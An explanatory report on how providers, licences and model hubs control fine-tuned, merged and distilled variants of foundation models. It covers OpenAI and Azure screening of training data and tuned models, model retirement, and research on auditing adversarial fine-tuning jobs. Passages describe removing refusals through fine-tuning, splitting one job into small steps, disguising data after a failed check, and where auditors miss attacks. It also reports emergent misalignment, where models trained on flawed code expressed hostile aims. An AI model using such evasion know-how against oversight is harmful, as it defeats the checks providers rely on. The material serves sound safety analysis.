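# Contractual and platform controls on fine-tuning and merging of foundation models

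## Model variants and the three ways of controlling them

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data so that it can serve as the starting point for many tasks. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight regardless of its licence.

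Developers of both kinds try to limit who may make variants of their models (models made by changing or combining existing ones) and on what terms. They allow changes only within their own service, attach licence terms to the weights they release, or restrict downloads and hosting, often through a model hub, a site that stores and distributes models. Variants are numerous because they take little computing to make. *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) puts the pretraining of a large model, the first, general stage of its training, at about 10^25 arithmetic operations and several months on thousands of processors. A single processor can be enough to adapt an existing model.

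### Fine-tuning, adapters, merging and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The training program runs each example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so the new version is as large as the original. Each new version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, therefore takes up another 350 gigabytes. Developers use the same kind of training to make a model refuse dangerous requests. The refusals therefore depend on the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and more fine-tuning can change them.

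Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much lighter method. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Hu and colleagues freeze each such matrix W and train only a correction to it, and they force the correction to be the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W becomes W + BA

If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16 (the rank is the width of the thin matrices), B has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Together they hold about 131,000 entries, or 0.8% of the number in W. B starts as all zeros, so the model begins training unchanged. The method assumes that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to fit into so few numbers. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. For GPT-3, they used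 rank 4, corrected only some of the matrices, and cut the file for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

That small file is an adapter, often called a LoRA after the paper. It does nothing without the base model but contains none of that model's weights, so people can share it without sharing the model. Anyone who has both can compute W + BA once and save the result, which has the same form as a fully fine-tuned model.

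Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, without new training. In the common method the merged model consists of the base weights plus a weighted sum of the differences that each fine-tune made:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁(θ₁ − θ_base) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ_base) + …

Here θ_base stands for all the weights of the base model, θ₁ and θ₂ for those of two fine-tunes, and each λ sets how strongly a fine-tune counts. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* with image classifiers fine-tuned on eight separate tasks. A merge of two kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. The researchers also searched Hugging Face, the largest model hub, for other people's fine-tunes to add to their own text models, and found 427 candidates. The gain was small (average scores rose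 from 78.1 to 78.6), but it required no training data from those models' makers.

The addition runs entry by entry, so the models must share an architecture, with the same number of matrices in the same shapes. Usually they must also be fine-tunes of the same base, which keeps their weights in correspondence. Models that start training from different random numbers store what they learn in different places, so a weight in one has no particular relation to the weight in the same position in another. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity* (2024) offers an explanation of why adding fine-tunes of one base works. It finds that the merged model's internal signals are close to a combination of the signals in the separate fine-tunes. There are ways around both requirements. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) stacks some layers of one model on layers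 of another without averaging, and *NinaXander* (2026) joins models of different architectures through a connecting piece. That piece needs training, so the result is no longer strictly a merge.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so the two can differ in architecture and the teacher can be a closed model behind an API. Distillation is also hard for outsiders to see. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced what went into Olmo 3 Instruct, an unusually well-documented open model, and found 409 upstream models, datasets and other components, up to eight steps back. Part of that depth comes from training data that other models helped to produce.

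### How many variants there are

Published counts also include quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Duan and colleagues showed each type's share on Hugging Face in slides at ICML in July 2025, but did not date the data. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a later count, made on 3 February 2026.

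| Type of variant | Share, Duan and colleagues | Number, Wei and colleagues | Share of the four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes | 50% | 243,502 | 37% |
| Adapters | 33% | 270,177 | 41% |
| Quantized copies | 10% | 124,908 | 19% |
| Merges | 4% | 14,455 | 2% |

The two counts may have used different methods, which could explain part of the drop in fine-tunes. A move towards adapters is still plausible. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that only about half the variants of an early Stable Diffusion model used adapters, compared with the overwhelming majority for newer models such as Flux and Llama 3. The shares are different again when measured by downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tunes and 4% to quantized copies.

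All of these figures depend on what uploaders declare. Wei and colleagues could find a parent for only 750,495 of the 2,556,240 models on the site, and the rest are a mixture of originals and unlabelled variants. An earlier study, *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), found that about 71% of uploaders did not state the type of their variant. Counts differ even for a single model family. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research (2026), gives 151,448 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba's own figure, in Fortune (2026), is more than 300,000.

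### Sanctioned does not mean safe

An unsanctioned variant is one that someone makes or shares without the original developer's permission or against its terms, whether or not the variant is harmful. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on Korean recipes and uploads it without the notice that the licence requires has made an unsanctioned but harmless variant. Someone who removes the refusals from a model under the Apache 2.0 licence has probably broken none of its terms, because that licence allows modification and does not restrict how the model is used. Controlling variants is therefore an imperfect way to control harm, and evidence that a developer's terms are widely obeyed would not by itself show that the variants in circulation are safe.

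A derivative is a variant that a particular licence or law treats as based on the original, so that duties attach to it. For example, it is open to dispute whether a distilled student model is a derivative of its teacher.

### Why limit variants, and why not

The main safety reason for controlling variants is that a small amount of training can undo a model's safeguards and leave its abilities intact. Ilharco and colleagues showed how much training can change behaviour by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, an old model without modern safeguards, on toxic internet comments. The share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic rose from 4.8% to 57%, while its ability to predict ordinary Wikipedia text hardly changed. Their purpose was benign, and they then subtracted the difference from the original model, which reduced the toxic share to 0.8%. Another reason is accountability, since a variant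 may benefit from a well-known model's name while nobody can say what went into it. *modelDNA* (2026) describes the case of Reflection-70B, which its maker marketed in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune until outsiders compared the weights and found that the claims did not hold up. Developers also have commercial reasons for control. Meta's Llama 3 licence, as Duan and colleagues quote it, forbade customers to use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. This term protects Meta from competitors more obviously than it protects the public from harm.

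A less familiar argument is that traits can spread through the whole population of variants even if nobody wanted them in general use, because people keep copying the versions they like. Suppose users prefer models that refuse a little less. Each uploader makes a small, defensible change, and after several rounds the usual starting point refuses far less than the original did, though no one decided that it should. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gives this mechanism some support. It found that traits change fast and in consistent directions down model families, although it measured labels such as licence and language, not behaviour. The mechanism also needs long lines of descent, which seem to be the exception. Wei and colleagues scored 29,286 variants that had descendants of their own on what other developers did in the 90 days after each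 variant's release, from +1 if they built on the variant to −1 if they kept building on its parent. The average was −0.53. Most builders go back to the parent, so an odd trait in one variant has fewer chances to spread. This seems to weaken the argument, though a few very popular variants could still carry a trait a long way.

Most reasons for changing a model are ordinary, which is an argument against limiting such changes. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) examined user discussions in which people ask how to fine-tune Llama 3.1 on a Korean dataset or how to get a model to read handwriting. A developer in another country may never address such needs, and may not know about them. Hugging Face (2026) makes the same case for governments, which can fine-tune open-weight models on local data under their own law and run them on domestic machines, with less dependence on foreign cloud companies.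 Research depends on the same freedom. The merging experiments described above required weights that the experimenters could take apart, and much of the work on how safeguards fail requires them too.

Free modification also lets small developers compete with those who can afford pretraining. By Hugging Face's figures, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, much of it from people who adapt and repackage larger firms' models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) also cites lower costs and a wish for more control over how AI works. Both organisations have a stake in openness, and Hugging Face's business depends on it, but the download figures do not appear slanted to serve that interest. A rule that stopped all unapproved variants would stop much useful work to reach the small part that is dangerous, and the hub's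 labels do not show how small that part is.

### Prevent, detect or sanction

The three controls differ most in whether they prevent an act the developer does not want, detect it, or only carry the threat of a sanction. A control prevents the act if a person cannot do it without breaking in somewhere. It detects the act if it lets the developer or the hub find out. If it only carries the threat of a sanction, such as a closed account or a lawsuit, the person can still take the risk. A sanction depends on detection and on someone with the means and the will to impose it.

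**The provider's own service.** In hosted fine-tuning, a customer orders a training job through the provider's API, and the weights ordinarily stay with the provider. This prevents the customer from merging the model with another or training it further in private, because both need the weights. For the jobs it accepts, the provider relies on detection, screening the training data before the job and the tuned model after it. It can also close an account. Keeping the weights does not prevent distillation, because every paying customer receives outputs that could be used as training data. The provider can forbid that use and watch for suspicious traffic, but it cannot withhold the outputs without withholding the product.

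**The licence.** A licence may contain use restrictions, which forbid certain purposes such as making weapons, and a pass-through clause, which obliges anyone who shares a derivative to impose the same terms on the next recipient. These terms can't stop someone who already has the file from misusing it, or show the developer what that person does with it. On its own, a licence provides only the threat of a sanction. That threat must also reach later recipients. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) points out that duties pass down chains of fine-tunes, adapters, quantized copies and merges, and the last person in the chain may never have dealt with the developer. Detection requires a separate method, such as *modelDNA*, which compares samples of weights to establish parentage and can estimate the proportions in which a merge mixed its parents. The tool returns no verdict when the evidence is thin,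 because its makers consider a false accusation worse than a missed case.

A model hub can require users to accept terms, identify themselves or get approval before they download a model, which is called gating. It can also take a model down. When the developer must approve each user, anyone it turns away cannot download the model from that site. A tick-box prevents almost nothing and mainly records who agreed to what. The hub is also well placed to detect variants because so many of them pass through it, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) called Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy for this reason. But the hub controls only its own servers, so taking a model down does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

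## Fine-tuning inside a provider's own service

Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer change a closed model without holding its weights. OpenAI will stop taking new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of several of the same models through its cloud business, Azure, and plans to continue for longer. Both companies check the training data and the finished model. Both also keep the weights, which probably gives them more control than the checks do, since that control still works when a check misses something.

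### From account to trained model

Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort customer emails into claims, complaints and questions. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, so the insurer needs an account that has already been used for fine-tuning. On Azure it needs a subscription, a project in Foundry (Microsoft's platform for AI models) and staff with the right permissions. Microsoft's current rules let an ordinary user train a model, but only an owner can deploy it (put it into service). This helps the insurer supervise its own staff. The provider mainly uses the account to bill the insurer and, if necessary, cut off its access.

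The insurer puts its examples in a text file, with an email and the answer the model should give on each line. Both services accept as few as ten examples. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, improvements appear with 50 to 100 examples, though the right number varies greatly. Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands, and accepts files of up to 512 megabytes. Nobody is likely to read a file that large, so the first check has to be automatic.

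Before training begins on Azure, a program scans the training file for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and a category Microsoft calls "hate and fairness". The job fails if the program finds harmful content above a set severity level, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. The customer then receives a message naming the categories and pays nothing.

OpenAI's guide does not describe the equivalent scan, but a user copied the scan's refusal message into *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The message gives two possible grounds: the file contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's policies, or it attempts to create model outputs that violate them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples, which makes sense because the insurer's real emails will include threats and abuse from angry customers.

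If the file passes, training starts with the method and base model the customer has chosen. The base model can be one of the customer's own earlier fine-tunes. Azure trains a LoRA adapter, which takes minutes to hours. Both services save a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model at that stage, after each full pass through the data, and they keep the last three. Azure customers can also pause a job and use the model as it stands, but only after Azure has completed its safety evaluation of that checkpoint. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the evaluation by stopping shortly before the end.

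### The test of the finished model

OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories. Azure uses the same four as for the data. Here they are matched by subject:

| Subject | OpenAI's categories | Azure's category |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and threats | hate; hate/threatening; harassment/threatening | hate and fairness |
| Violence | violence | violence |
| Sexual content | sexual; sexual/minors | sexual |
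| Self-harm | self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | self-harm |
| Help with crime | illicit | no separate category |
| Advice that violates OpenAI's policies | advice | no separate category |
| Support for ideologies that violate them | propaganda | no separate category |
| Sensitive data | sensitive; highly-sensitive | no separate category |

The extra categories matter for safety. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers instructions for illegal acts, and although its example is shoplifting, the definition is broad enough to include weapons and hacking. Azure may count some of those requests as violence, but a model that explained how to commit tax fraud would not clearly fail any of Azure's four categories.

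Each of OpenAI's categories has its own pass threshold. If too many test examples fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category was responsible. OpenAI does not give the numerical thresholds. A threshold implies some tolerance, so a model that occasionally gives a harmful answer can pass.

Azure tests the fine-tuned model by simulating conversations with it and scoring the replies with the same kind of automatic measures that Microsoft uses on its base models. If the rate of harmful replies is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model and is not charged for the training. Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers cannot change them, even if they have configured their own content filters. A crime fiction publisher that wants bloody scenes therefore faces the same limit as a bank. Microsoft's description names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o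 mini and GPT-4, so the test may differ for newer models.

A customer can fine-tune its own earlier fine-tune, so it could try to remove a model's refusals through several small jobs, each of which might look harmless compared with the previous version. Azure holds every version to the same fixed thresholds, so these changes cannot add up to a result that the test would have blocked in a single job. This only holds for behaviour that appears in the simulated conversations.

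Microsoft wants its screening to catch accidents and to stop people who deliberately adapt powerful models for harm. These aims conflict somewhat. An honest customer needs to know why a job failed, and both services name the category, but this also shows a dishonest customer what to disguise next time, and Azure does not charge for the failed attempt. Azure also keeps only the verdict, deployable or not, from its evaluation of the model, and does not store training data for that purpose. This protects confidential material, such as the insurer's emails, but leaves little from the evaluation for anyone who later investigates a series of failed jobs. Neither company's guide gives the share of harmful jobs that its checks catch.

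### Files refused without an obvious reason

Developers complain that the checks also stop harmless work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user reported that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and every GPT-4o model. The user had run each entry through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very sensitive setting, and it had flagged nothing. OpenAI accepted the same file for GPT-3.5, an older model. Another participant complained that a developer could spend time and money perfecting a dataset and then have OpenAI block it a month later.

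A second thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, concerns the safety test of the finished model. A developer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into step-by-step analysis plans, and the resulting model failed the test. The developer then repeated an earlier job that had produced a passing model, using the same dataset and settings, but the new model failed too. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem and advised waiting a day or two before trying again.

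The second case looks like a fault in the test, given the repeated job and the fix. The first is harder to judge because other people cannot see the file. The moderation model flagged nothing, but it checks only the content of each entry, while OpenAI's message also refers to the outputs a model would learn from the file as a whole. OpenAI may also apply stricter checks to newer models, which would explain why it accepted the file for GPT-3.5. These anecdotes come from people with a problem to report, so they cannot show how often OpenAI refuses harmless files. They do show that OpenAI names a policy or a category when it refuses a file, and the developer has to guess which examples caused the refusal.

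### After release

Once the insurer's model has passed, it receives a name, which the insurer's software uses to send it emails. Every request still goes through the provider's machines. On Azure, the customer pays by the hour to keep a fine-tuned model deployed, and Azure deletes a deployment that has received no requests for 15 days. The model remains in storage, and the customer can deploy it again. Deleting idle deployments is more a housekeeping measure than a safety measure, but it tends to reduce the number of variants in service.

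OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how OpenAI can respond in stages to misuse of GPT-5 and later models. Automatic classifiers sort requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. A business can also attach a code to each of its users, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole company. These codes are optional, and a blocked person may open a new account with the business unless the business prevents this.

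It is unclear whether this procedure covers fine-tunes. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide lists only models from the GPT-4.1 family, which came out before GPT-5. OpenAI also reserves the right to limit access or block an account over suspicious activity that violates its safety policies, which would apply to customers with fine-tunes too. A customer whose fine-tuned model passed the test by luck or disguise still has to use it where OpenAI can see the requests.

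### What the customer never receives

The insurer pays for the training and may be the only user of the result, but it never gets the weights. Azure customers can copy a checkpoint from one subscription to another, but the copy stays inside Azure. The insurer therefore cannot merge its variant with anyone else's. The nearest substitute is to fine-tune first on one dataset and then on another, and each job goes through screening again.

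The insurer cannot redistribute the variant either. It can sell a product built on the variant, but the product's users reach the model through the insurer's account, which the provider can close. The insurer could give its training file to another company, which could order the same job, but that company would need its own account, and its file and model would go through the same checks. Companies therefore cannot share a variant of a closed model directly, the way they can share an adapter on a model hub.

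Distillation remains the main gap in these controls. In its guide, OpenAI teaches customers to distill by collecting good answers from a large model such as GPT-4.1 and training GPT-4.1 mini on them. OpenAI permits this because both models stay within its service, but the technique works just as well when customers train an open-weight model on their own machines.

### Retirement as a recall

A provider that keeps the weights can also shut down every fine-tuned variant at once. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, its fine-tunes stop on the same schedule. Microsoft says Azure works in an equivalent way, returning a "gone" error for each request to a retired model. The provider doesn't need to trace the variants, ask their owners to delete them or go to court, because no copies exist outside its service. A developer has no comparable way to withdraw the variants of an open-weight model.

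Retiring a model is a crude safety measure because it stops harmless fine-tunes, such as the insurer's email sorter, along with any dangerous ones. The insurer must then pay to build a replacement. Retirement is also usually slow. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it can move faster for safety or compliance reasons, for example if it discovers a serious flaw in a model's fine-tunes. In some cases, OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to a customer that wants to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

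Little evidence suggests that OpenAI uses ordinary retirements to control variants. In an email announcing a batch of shutdowns for 2026, copied into the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gave its reasons as better reliability and a simpler choice of models. The recall is a by-product of maintaining a product line, though it would work the same way in an emergency.

### OpenAI closes its service

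On 7 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning and barred organisations that had never used it from starting jobs. On 2 July it extended the bar to organisations that had not sent a request to a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with models fine-tuned from them, are due to shut down eight days later, on 14 January.

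Customers had reason to expect longer notice. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one participant worried about having wasted money on fine-tunes of GPT-4.1 mini. Another replied that the model had no shutdown date yet and would probably get six months' notice. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice, half the minimum in its policy for generally available models. OpenAI did not explain the difference in the notice.

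OpenAI attributed the wind-down to lower demand. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email to developers, in which OpenAI argued that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. OpenAI said that giving such a model good instructions is cheaper and faster than training it, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". This explanation suits Sawers's publisher, Tessl, which sells tools for customising coding agents without retraining the model. But Microsoft gives similar advice even though it still sells fine-tuning. In *AI on Azure 101*, from 30 October 2026, a Microsoft employee recommends trying an existing model first and skipping training if that model does the job.

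Participants in the forum suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money or computing power, which would fit the facts, but OpenAI has not given this as a reason. It also did not mention safety in the passages that Sawers quotes, and the state of the service gives little support for a safety motive. By spring 2026, participants could fine-tune only the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, a small reasoning model. These were all about a year old, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already largely avoided the risk of customers removing the safeguards from its strongest models by not offering those models for fine-tuning.

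Whatever the motive for the wind-down, OpenAI's customers will have no self-serve way to make new variants from January 2027, though the announcement leaves open whether OpenAI will train models for particular customers by arrangement. Customers who still need a variant may move to open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without OpenAI's screening. It is unknown how many will, but if many do, OpenAI will have fewer variants of its own models to supervise, and there will be more variants that no provider can withdraw.

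### Who still tunes closed models

Microsoft has the clearest published schedule. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February 2026 post on its Foundry blog, Microsoft told customers that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of those two models. Anyone who wanted to keep that option had to become a fine-tuning customer by 31 March. In April, weeks before OpenAI announced its retreat, Microsoft (2026) also expanded reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to at least 13 Azure regions at lower prices. In this method, a grader scores the model's answers and training favours the better ones.

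The same base model can therefore have two end dates. On Azure, existing customers can keep training for at least six months after the base model retires, and their fine-tunes run for a year after its retirement. Microsoft's dates appear below beside those for OpenAI's own service. OpenAI's o4-mini date comes from *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) on TecAdmin, a minor technical site.

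| Base model | Fine-tunes end at OpenAI | Base retires on Azure | Azure training continues until at least | Fine-tunes end on Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

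Providers can change these dates. In February Microsoft planned to end GPT-4o fine-tunes on 31 March 2027, and it has since added six months. Retiring a model on one service also doesn't withdraw all of its fine-tunes. As the table shows, OpenAI's shutdown of GPT-4.1 affects only the fine-tunes on its own service, and those on Azure have nine more months. Every company that holds the weights has to act to withdraw every variant, but only a few identifiable companies hold them, so a coordinated recall would be feasible.

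New customers have fewer choices on Azure than the table may suggest. Customers who have not started training a base model before it retires cannot start afterwards, so a company that OpenAI turned away in May had until October to switch to GPT-4.1 on Azure. According to The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft presented seven new models of its own in June, including a reasoning model called MAI-Thinking-1, and is letting outside developers fine-tune its in-house models for the first time. It also offers "Frontier Tuning", which uses reinforcement learning on records of a company's own work. In Microsoft's internal test, a model tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 while running up to ten times more efficiently. If that result holds up outside Microsoft, it weakens OpenAI's argument that good instructions have made most fine-tuning unnecessary.

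There is less evidence about other providers. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered fine-tuning of its Gemini models through its cloud platform, Vertex AI, and that customers could fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's platform, Bedrock. He does not give model versions or terms for either.

### Services that return the weights

A different kind of service does the training and gives the customer the result. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, launched one called Tinker in 2025. It works only with open-weight models, from small ones to very large ones such as Alibaba's Qwen-235B-A22B. The customer writes a training program and runs it on an ordinary computer, while Tinker does the heavy computation on its own cluster. Thinking Machines uses LoRA so that many customers' jobs can share the same machines, which lowers the cost. One command passes examples through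 the model and calculates how the adapter's weights should change, and another makes the model generate text.

This gives customers far more freedom than OpenAI's service, where they choose a training method from a short list. Early users included a Princeton group that trained models to prove mathematical theorems and a Stanford group working on chemistry. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B on difficult tasks in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. This freedom also makes screening harder. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training material during the job, so the provider may not have a complete file to scan beforehand.

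Customers can download the adapters they train on Tinker. Since the base model is public, they can then combine it with their adapter, merge the result with other models or upload it to a hub. Thinking Machines has a use policy and can close an account, but it cannot withdraw a file a customer has already downloaded. If it stopped supporting Qwen, downloaded Qwen adapters would still work elsewhere.

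Other companies now sell this independence as an advantage. In July 2026 the cloud company Crusoe introduced a service that fine-tunes open-weight models and returns the weights in a standard format that can run anywhere. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) quotes an executive promising that "your data and weights stay yours". This would appeal to a customer that has just learned when its GPT-4.1 fine-tunes will stop working. A training service for open-weight models could still screen jobs, and it might catch customers who are careless or lack the skill to train a model themselves. But anyone it refused could download the same base model and rent a processor from someone else.

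## What screening of training data and tuned models detects

A provider that screens fine-tuning jobs may look for harmful examples in the training file, harmful behaviour in the finished model, or signs that the customer intends to do harm. A job can have one of these without the others. An insurer that wants a model to recognise threatening letters has to train it on threatening letters, so its examples look harmful although the job is harmless. Training can also produce a dangerous model from examples that all look harmless.

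| Stage | Harmful examples | Harmful model | Harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the training file | yes, in the categories it covers | no, the model does not exist yet | only if the file shows it openly |
| Test of the finished model | no | yes, if the test questions bring the behaviour out | no |
| Monitoring of live requests | no | yes, once users run into the behaviour | partly, from what the customer asks for |
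| Audit of the file and both models together | yes | yes, with questions suited to the file | partly, by inference |

Reviewers have to infer intent by comparing the training file, the model and the customer's requests, because no stage of screening detects it directly. OpenAI and Microsoft do not describe any such comparison in their guides.

Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, warned in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) that detecting harmful training data would not be enough. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, both now obsolete, and found that popular, entirely harmless datasets could weaken a model's refusals. Researchers have also shown that checking training examples one by one does not reliably stop a determined customer.

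### An auditor for the whole job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried a broader check. They gave an AI agent the training file, the original model and the tuned model, and asked it how risky the job was. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with written instructions and no special training. (Carlini works at Anthropic, and Schulman at Thinking Machines, the company behind Tinker.)

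The agent typically opens some of the training examples, guesses what the training is for, and tests the guess by sending the same question to both models. If only the tuned model gives a harmful answer, the training is the likely cause. The agent can also have a smaller model summarise the whole file in chunks, so that a few bad lines in a long file do not go unread. It can write and run short programs, and it can run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or adapted to what it found in the file. At the end, the agent gives a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider sets the threshold for an alarm.

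Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 models they had tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight reproduced attacks from earlier research, and five were harmless. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools. With all its tools, it caught the eight hostile models in 56.2% of their audits, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| What the agent could use | Hostile jobs caught at 1% false alarms | Hostile jobs caught at 5% false alarms |
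|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Fixed benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File, questions and fixed benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| File, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the file | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including running programs | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With either the file or the benchmark alone, the agent caught about a fifth of the hostile jobs. These two conditions roughly correspond to the two checks that commercial services run separately. The agent did much better when it could use one to interpret the other.

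The 1% column is unreliable, though. Without the ability to run programs, the agent's detection rate falls from 56.2% to 4.2%, while the 5% column hardly changes. A rate of 1% here means one false alarm in 100 audits, so the drop is unlikely to be due to the missing tool alone and more probably occurred because a few audits of harmless jobs happened to receive very high scores. One false alarm in audits of 100 different jobs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from far below 1% to about 5%, and the uncertainty is greater here because these were repeated audits of only five jobs.

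Some of the false alarms also reflected real safety problems. A model tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Egler and colleagues counted the model as harmless because nobody had intended to weaken its refusals, but a provider might still want to know about the problem. They deliberately chose difficult harmless cases, so a service that mostly tunes models for tasks like sorting email could see fewer false alarms.

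The detection rate is an average over eight attacks. The agent caught each of them at least some of the time, but some much less often than others. A hostile customer who knew which attacks the agent tended to miss could choose those and be caught less often than the average.

Egler and colleagues also had ten agents audit a job separately and an eleventh review their work and investigate further. When the agents could only read the training file and question the models, this version caught 49.4% of hostile jobs without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single-agent audit with those tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so money is not much of an obstacle even to the ten-agent version. Sonnet 4 is now an old model and a newer one might do better, but no repeat of the test appears to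 have been published.

### What an alarm is worth

In the experiment, most of the jobs were hostile. On a real service, almost all of them are probably harmless, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are hostile, and its auditor performs as it did in the study:

- Of the 10 hostile jobs, it flags 10 × 0.562, or about 5.6.
- Of the 9,990 harmless jobs, it flags 9,990 × 0.01, or about 100.
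- The hostile share of flagged jobs is 5.6 / (5.6 + 99.9), or about 5.3%.

About 18 of every 19 flagged jobs are therefore harmless, and the auditor still misses four or five hostile ones. A provider that closed accounts based only on a flag would mostly punish innocent customers.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. If an auditor caught all 10 hostile jobs but still raised 100 false alarms, only 9% of the jobs it flagged would be hostile. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 36%, even if detection stayed at 56.2%. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, there would be about 500 false alarms and the share would fall to about 1%. The number of hostile jobs is invented, since no provider publishes one, and the result depends heavily on it. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were hostile and the original detection and false-alarm rates stayed the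 same, the share would also be about 36%.

An alarm is still useful for choosing which jobs a person should review. A reviewer would have about 106 jobs to examine instead of 10,000, and each would be some 50 times as likely to be hostile as a job picked at random. A provider could staff this review, but it would help only if reviewers can tell hostile jobs from harmless ones. They could start with the agent's written reasons.

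Other detection methods have similar false-alarm rates. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that looks for tasks on which someone has poisoned a model's training data. In three runs on 48 clean models, it wrongly flagged one model in two of the runs and two in the other, a rate of 2% to 4%. On 10,000 jobs, that would mean roughly 200 to 400 false alarms. It flagged the same model in all three runs because that model had learned to use the word "record" in almost every answer to a certain task. Repeating a check can remove random errors, but not false alarms caused by a consistent, harmless habit like this one.

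### Emergent misalignment

Some harm does not appear in any single training example. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, which here means anything from misogyny to an intent to destroy humanity. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, reported about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

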